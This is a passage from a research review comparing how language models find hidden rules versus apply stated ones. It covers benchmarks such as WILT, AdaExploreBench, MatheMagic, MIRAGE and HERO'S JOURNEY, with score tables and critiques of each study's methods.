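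By turn 14, the model had learned that "desk, sofa, lamp" fits the rule and that "rock, tree, river" doesn't. The obvious conclusion was "man-made things", and the model had come close on turn 11 with "man-made components of engineered systems". It then guessed "non-living things" and "countable nouns", and ran out of turns. The model had the evidence it needed but failed to put it together. Too few attempts at refutation can hardly explain the loss, since the judge had labelled nine of its 14 tests as negative.

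GPT-5.2-Chat proposed a rule about spelling or sound at least once in 92% of the games it lost. This figure probably exaggerates the importance of such rules. A lost game lasts 20 turns, while the model's wins took 5.6 on average, so it had far more chances to propose an odd rule in the games it lost. A model may try these rules after its better ideas have failed, rather than fail because of them.

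### Finding evidence and using it

When a benchmark supplies a fixed set of examples, the model doesn't choose what to observe. InductionBench gives the model enough strings to determine the rule, so the score can't measure whether the model would have thought to try those strings. A game such as ARC-AGI-3 can measure this, but its score also depends on planning, keeping track of earlier answers and knowing when to stop. Wason's students kept a written record so that the task wouldn't test their memory.

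*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier numerical version that tests some of these skills separately. Each of its 50 hidden rules takes three numbers and returns "true" or "false". A model may test up to 30 triples and then gets one guess, which it writes as a short Python function. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, identifying 14 of the 50 rules, followed by OpenAI's o1-mini with 13 and o1-preview with 12.

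They then gave models the tests chosen by other models, along with the answers, and asked for the rule in a single turn. With the tests chosen by a version of GPT-4o, o1-mini found 19 rules, six more than in the full game. It was better at drawing conclusions from good evidence than at finding that evidence.

The records also show failures that have little to do with induction. DeepSeek-V2.5 repeated an earlier test almost ten times per rule on average, although the instructions asked for new tests and repeats give no new information. The o1 models hardly ever repeated a test but often stopped early. In one game, the rule was that the numbers never increase from left to right. After trying five triples of equal numbers, which all fitted the rule, o1-preview guessed "all three are equal" with 21 tests left.

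The model had also tried four triples of unequal numbers, so it wasn't testing only triples that fit its guess. But all four contained an increase, as 1, 2, 3 does, and got a "no". A single falling triple, such as 3, 2, 1, would have refuted the guess. Counting a model's negative tests isn't enough to measure how well it looks for evidence, because some of those tests can't refute its guess.

### When the rule changes

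In these games, an answer stays true once the model has found it, but in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) it can stop being true. In one of the benchmark's 256 scenarios, the model schedules work in a factory. For each order, it is given eight numbers, such as the remaining hours of labour and the trend in a production line's output, and picks one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another line. Three of the eight numbers determine the best action, and the model isn't told which three or how they combine.

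There are 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the model may invent up to 16 cases of its own and see how well each action would do. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without warning. One relevant number is replaced by another, and the effect of a second number reverses.

The scores below give partial credit for nearly optimal actions. Random choices would score 0 and perfect ones 100:

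| Model | Standard test | No rule change | Past cases stay visible | Forced to invent more cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest on the standard test, with 67.3, but wasn't tested on the other versions. Across the seven models that were, keeping past cases visible raised the score by 10.3 points on average, and removing the rule change raised it by 5.3. Forcing models to invent more cases increased the average number invented from about 43 to 63 but lowered the score by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

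Wang and colleagues infer that the models' main difficulty is choosing informative cases, though they acknowledge they didn't measure this directly. The third column of scores only weakly supports this inference, because the standard test deletes each batch from the model's view after scoring it. A model that can still see past batches therefore has more evidence, regardless of how good its cases were. Giving one model the cases that another had chosen, as in WILT, would be a better check.

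Old evidence can also mislead once the rule has changed. Qwen3.8-27B is the only model in the table that did worse when past cases stayed visible. In that version, it almost never retested a case it had invented before the change. Across all eight models, the reports before and after the change were identical in 36% of episodes.

Sometimes a model finds the right evidence and still keeps the old rule. In the factory scenario, the correct response to a rising trend in output was milder action at first and stronger action after the rule changed. GPT-6 Sol then invented two cases that differed only in this trend, which was the comparison it needed. The results favoured stronger action when the trend was higher, but the model still reported at the end that a rising trend required milder action.

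## Which is harder for models when the task is the same?

Neither deduction nor induction is always harder for models. When the hidden rule came from a short list and a computer did the calculation, models found rules more reliably than they applied them. When models did the calculation themselves, most did better with a stated rule than with hundreds of examples.

Scores on separate benchmarks can't show whether deduction or induction is harder for models, because the problems differ in too many other ways. *CL-bench* reports that models solved its inductive categories about 6% less often than its deductive ones, and concludes that induction is harder. But the gap may come from differences in the amount of reading or the number of steps. *Wiring the 'Why'* pools published scores by type of reasoning and calls for more experiments that test models under comparable settings. A matched experiment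 uses the same problems and changes only whether the model gets the rule or the examples.

### Each task contains some of the other

Even a matched experiment can't separate deduction and induction completely. To check a guess that 76 + 76 = 174 is a sum in base 8, a solver has to add the numbers in base 8, which is deduction. A model that is bad at adding in base 8 may therefore reject the right base. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Inductive Reasoning Capabilities and Problem Solving*, Chen, Sætre and Miyao argue that testing rule-finding alone is too narrow, because induction usually comes together with applying rules and checking results.

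Deductive tests can involve induction when a model is trained on them. RoBERTa was trained on many RuleTaker questions with their answers and had to infer a procedure that would produce those answers, since nobody had programmed it to chain rules. In this sense, BERT's failure to transfer between the two kinds of SimpleLogic problem was a failure of induction.

*Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) studies a small model that takes rules such as "A implies B" and "B implies C" and determines whether one letter leads to another. The model relies on induction heads, which are parts of a network that continue repeated patterns and, despite their name, don't infer general rules. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A comes up again. In this model, that simple mechanism carries out steps of a deduction.

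### One sum, asked both ways

Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in a deductive and an inductive form. There were four families of tasks:

- addition in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16
- finding the subject, verb and object in sentences with an unusual word order
- placing objects in a room where the compass directions have moved
- decoding text written in a cipher.

In the deductive form, the model reads the rule and works out each answer itself. In the inductive form, it reads solved examples and writes a Python function, which a Python interpreter then runs on new cases. Cheng and colleagues call this method SolverLearner. It is a sensible way to isolate rule-finding, because using the interpreter keeps calculation mistakes out of the inductive score.

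The inductive scores were near perfect in most settings. The deductive scores were lower, especially when the rule departed from a familiar one, as base 9 does from base 10. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the models were good at induction and relatively poor at deduction. But their appendix shows Claude 3 doing better in the deductive form on bases 8, 9 and 11 and on one of the ciphers.

The inductive problems were also quite easy. Here is the example sum in each of the five bases:

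| Base | 76 + 76 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 174 |
| 9 | 163 |
| 10 | 152 |
| 11 | 141 |
| 16 | EC |

The last digit is different in every row, so a single example identifies the base. Even without the list, the final 4 is enough, because the base must divide 12 − 4 = 8 and be larger than the digit 7, so it must be 8. A model that can write a program for adding in any base only has to fill in one number. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the range of possible functions was restricted.

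The interpreter makes the two scores hard to compare. Once a model finds the right base, Python gets every sum right, so the inductive score mostly reflects whether the model found one rule. The deductive score reflects how many separate sums the model could do without tools. A model that always recognises base 8 but gets 30% of its sums wrong would score 100% on induction and 70% on deduction, although it might do just as well on both if it could write a program each time. Cheng and colleagues note that they didn't test chain-of-thought prompting, which would probably have helped with carrying digits.

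The weakness with unfamiliar number bases may be mostly limited to older models. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a small experiment with non-decimal bases.

### The same comparison without an interpreter

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, ran a comparison in which the model always did the calculation itself. They took sums from a set of school mathematics problems and changed the arithmetic in one of nine ways, for example by adding 5 to every result or exchanging two digits. The model got 512 solved examples, a one-line statement of the rule, or both. About 20% of the answers were the same as in ordinary arithmetic, so a model could score about 20% by ignoring the change. These are the percentages of correct answers:

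| Model | 512 examples | Rule | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 65.2 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.7 | 63.5 | 72.2 |

Four of these five models did much better with the rule than with the examples, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found. GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples.

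The last column helps separate errors in finding the rule from errors in applying it. With both the rule and the examples, GPT-5 still got 3.6% of the answers wrong, presumably in most cases because it misapplied the rule. Without the rule, its error rate rose by 9.2 points. Qwen2.5 72B got 18.2% wrong with both, and its error rate rose by 30.7 points without the rule. Under these conditions, having to find the rule added more errors than having to apply it, in both the strongest model and a much weaker one.

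Adding examples to the rule raised GPT-5's score by 12.7 points, probably because the examples clarified the rule rather than because GPT-5 used induction in the usual sense. A one-line rule can be ambiguous. For example, if "the digits 1 and 7 were exchanged", 10 × 3 becomes 70 × 3 = 210, but it is unclear whether the 1 in 210 must also become a 7. O'Brien and colleagues often add a note that it must, and a few examples would also make this clear. The scores in the "Rule" column may therefore understate how well GPT-5 can apply a rule it has understood.

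Giving a model a clear rule isn't always enough either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.1 70B had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. Its instructions were to assume the statement was true, read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences got longer. So whether applying a rule is harder than finding it must depend partly on how many times the model has to apply it.

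### Right predictions without the right rule

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, kept the examples the same and changed the question. The model sees five pairs of lists that follow a hidden rule, such as

[A, B, C] → [B + C, B + C, C]

which turns [3, 4, 7] into [11, 11, 7]. One question asks for the rule, and another asks for the output of a new list. The rules use five simple operations: adding, copying or swapping numbers, filling in a constant, and multiplying by one number and adding another. The arithmetic was no obstacle for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every one of 100 calculations of this kind right in a separate test.

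Each score below is the percentage of 500 questions that a model answered correctly:

| Model | 3 numbers: rule | 3 numbers: new case | 8 numbers: rule | 8 numbers: new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 79 | 24 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 47 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 68 | 33 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 30 | 16 | 9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 26 | 0 | 6 |

With three numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 79% of the new cases but stated only 44% of the rules, so for at least 35% of the problems it gave the right prediction but couldn't give the right rule when asked. ConceptARC showed a similar mismatch between grids and rules. Ambiguous examples are unlikely to explain Claude's gap. For the rule above, "copy A" would give the same first number as "B + C" in only about one random list in 18, and in all five examples only about once in two million.

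Li and colleagues conclude that models are poor rule-based reasoners because their predictions rarely depend on an induced rule. This conclusion seems too general given the results for longer lists. On lists of eight numbers, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B got the rule right more often than the new case, perhaps because a prediction has to get all eight numbers right.

Predictions might also be easier to get right by luck. To check, Li and colleagues gave models three examples and changed one so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% on rules and from 66% to 15% on predictions. The predictions depended on the examples, so the model wasn't guessing, but this doesn't show that the two questions are equally difficult.

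Part of the gap seems to come from putting the rule into words. After GPT-4o saw five solved problems, its score on rules rose from 46% to 63%, while its score on predictions stayed at 76%. When it had to state the rule before applying it, its prediction score fell from 76% to 56%. *Think Through a Bottleneck* proposes that similar results on language puzzles occur because a verbal rule leaves out subtle details the model has detected, and each revision loses more.

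Training can also remove the gap between how well models predict new cases and how well they state rules. After Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 8,000 problems with lists of five numbers, it stated 89% of the rules and predicted 82% of the new cases. Whether models are better at predicting than at stating rules therefore depends partly on how much they have been trained on each.

### Help from similar examples

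A model that doesn't use a rule it can state may instead use the examples most similar to the new case. Suppose it has to transform [3, 4, 7] and has seen that [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7]. It only has to work out how the output changes when the middle number goes up by one. Li and colleagues call this neighbour-based reasoning. They define the distance between two lists as the largest difference between numbers in the same position, so [3, 4, 7] and [3, 3, 7] are at distance 1.

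They then chose the examples by their distance from the new case. With lists of five numbers and five examples, GPT-4o predicted 66% of cases correctly when the examples were random and 84% when all were within distance 1. It still predicted 49% correctly when every number in every example differed from its counterpart in the new case by more than 1. Similar examples help a good deal, but they can't account for all the correct predictions.

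When one of three examples, chosen at random, was false, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost between 66% and 77% of their correct predictions. A model that relied only on the nearest example would go wrong about a third of the time, so this result also suggests that the two models were combining the examples in some way.

However, the models often learned patterns that were reliable only for nearby inputs. Li and colleagues took cases that GPT-4o had predicted correctly from close examples and tested it on other inputs under the same rule. It got more than 90% of inputs within distance 1 right in one setting, but only about half right in another that covered the whole range of inputs. GPT-4o had learned more than a memorised answer but had not learned the full rule.

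### Why the findings don't conflict

Cheng and colleagues found that models were nearly perfect at finding rules, while Li and colleagues found that they missed more than half of them. Both findings can be true because the rules were not equally hard to find. Cheng and colleagues' task had only five possible bases. In MIRAGE, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, one of the five operations multiplies by a number from 1 to 9 and adds a number from 0 to 9, which allows 90 combinations. The rule can apply to any of seven selections of positions in a list of three, so this operation alone has 630 possibilities.

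Writing the rule as a program doesn't explain the difference. In a version of MIRAGE where the answer is a Python function, GPT-4 wrote the correct one for only 41% of the problems with three numbers. Results on InductionBench's harder classes of rules also suggest that success at induction depends mainly on how many possibilities the model has to consider.

These experiments also use "deduction" for different tasks. Cheng and colleagues give the model a rule and ask for its consequences. In MIRAGE, Li and colleagues use "deductive" for predicting a new case from examples, without giving the model the rule. MIRAGE therefore compares stating a rule with predicting from examples, and can't show whether applying a given rule is easy or hard.

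### Finding a rule without having to apply it

In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) tried to remove the application step altogether. The model reads sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and, without having to translate anything, answers a question about the language's grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns.

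Models already know many of the 195 languages in the test, which makes the results hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Luna could name 80% of the languages from 16 sentences. It scored 82.6% on the grammar questions when given only the language's name, and giving it up to 1,024 translated sentences barely raised that score. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, did somewhat better with sentences than with the name alone. But with up to 128 sentences, shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences changed these models' scores by at most 0.6 points, so the models can't have been closely comparing the sentences with their translations.

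Zhang and colleagues then replaced the letters in 127 of the languages with a cipher, which made almost all of them unrecognisable. The translations now helped, but mainly when English had the same grammar as the hidden language. With Japanese translations, Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74% of the languages that don't put the verb last as verb-final, like Japanese, compared with only 15% without translations. Prior knowledge had made the models look much better at induction than they were. On 24 languages that none of the models could usually identify, neither open model did better than always giving the most common answer.

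### Acting on a rule

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) adds more steps for the model to execute. It is a text game in which the player has to defeat a guardian. In one task, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon needed and its role determines the colour. If rangers require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, a guardian who is both requires a colossal grey one. The player never reads this rule but sees enough earlier adventures to infer it. To win, the player must go to the armoury, buy the right weapon, travel to the guardian and attack.

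Four tasks have hidden rules about items such as weapons. Four others have hidden rules about steps, such as performing a ritual before or after buying the weapon. The score for playing is

success rate × (*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of attempts that trying every option would take, and *t* is the number the player needed. Winning on the first attempt earns full marks, and winning on the last possible one earns nothing. With four options, a win on the second attempt earns a third of the marks.

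Zheng and colleagues also asked the players to state the rule, and another model, whose marks agreed well with human ones, scored the answers. These are averages over four tasks each, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Player | Items: stating the rule | Items: playing | Steps: stating the rule | Steps: playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79 | 68 | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47 | 71 | 35 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37 | 69 | 20 | 21 |
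| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 24 | 46 | 3 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13 | 32 | 2 | 21 |

On the item tasks, all four models were better at playing than at explaining the rules, as in MIRAGE. People showed the reverse, and they lost points by mistyping names or going to the wrong place. Only seven people took part, so their averages are rough.

Some of the models' success probably came from copying. In one item task, the guardian's class determines whether its role affects the weapon's size or its colour. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0 for stating this rule but 35 for playing. When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, the playing score followed the chance of picking the right weapon by copying one from the demonstrations. In four of the eight tasks, however, scores rose with the number of demonstrations until there were enough to determine the rule, then levelled off, as one would expect from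 real induction.

To separate knowing what to do from doing it, Zheng and colleagues had two models name the right item or steps in a single answer. On the item tasks, GPT-5.4 mini scored about 10 points higher this way than by playing, and on the step tasks it scored 27 points higher. It evidently worked out many answers that it failed to carry out. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) similarly reports that models can't always reproduce a player's strategy even when they correctly recognise it.

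Qwen3.5-27B also scored 20 points higher with direct answers on the item tasks, but 11 points lower with them on the step tasks. The scoring may explain this reversal, because a model that gets the steps wrong can try again for partial credit, while a wrong direct answer earns nothing. The models also had only 512 tokens per response, which leaves little room for written reasoning, so a larger limit might change both kinds of score.

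On the step tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's scores imply that about 48% of its direct answers were right, but it scored only 21 when playing. It therefore lost about 27 points in acting on its answers and about 52 before it had to act. Those 52 points can't all be attributed to induction, because answering directly also requires applying the rule to a new guardian. Zheng and colleagues didn't include a version that states the rule, so their results don't show how many of those points the model lost in finding it.
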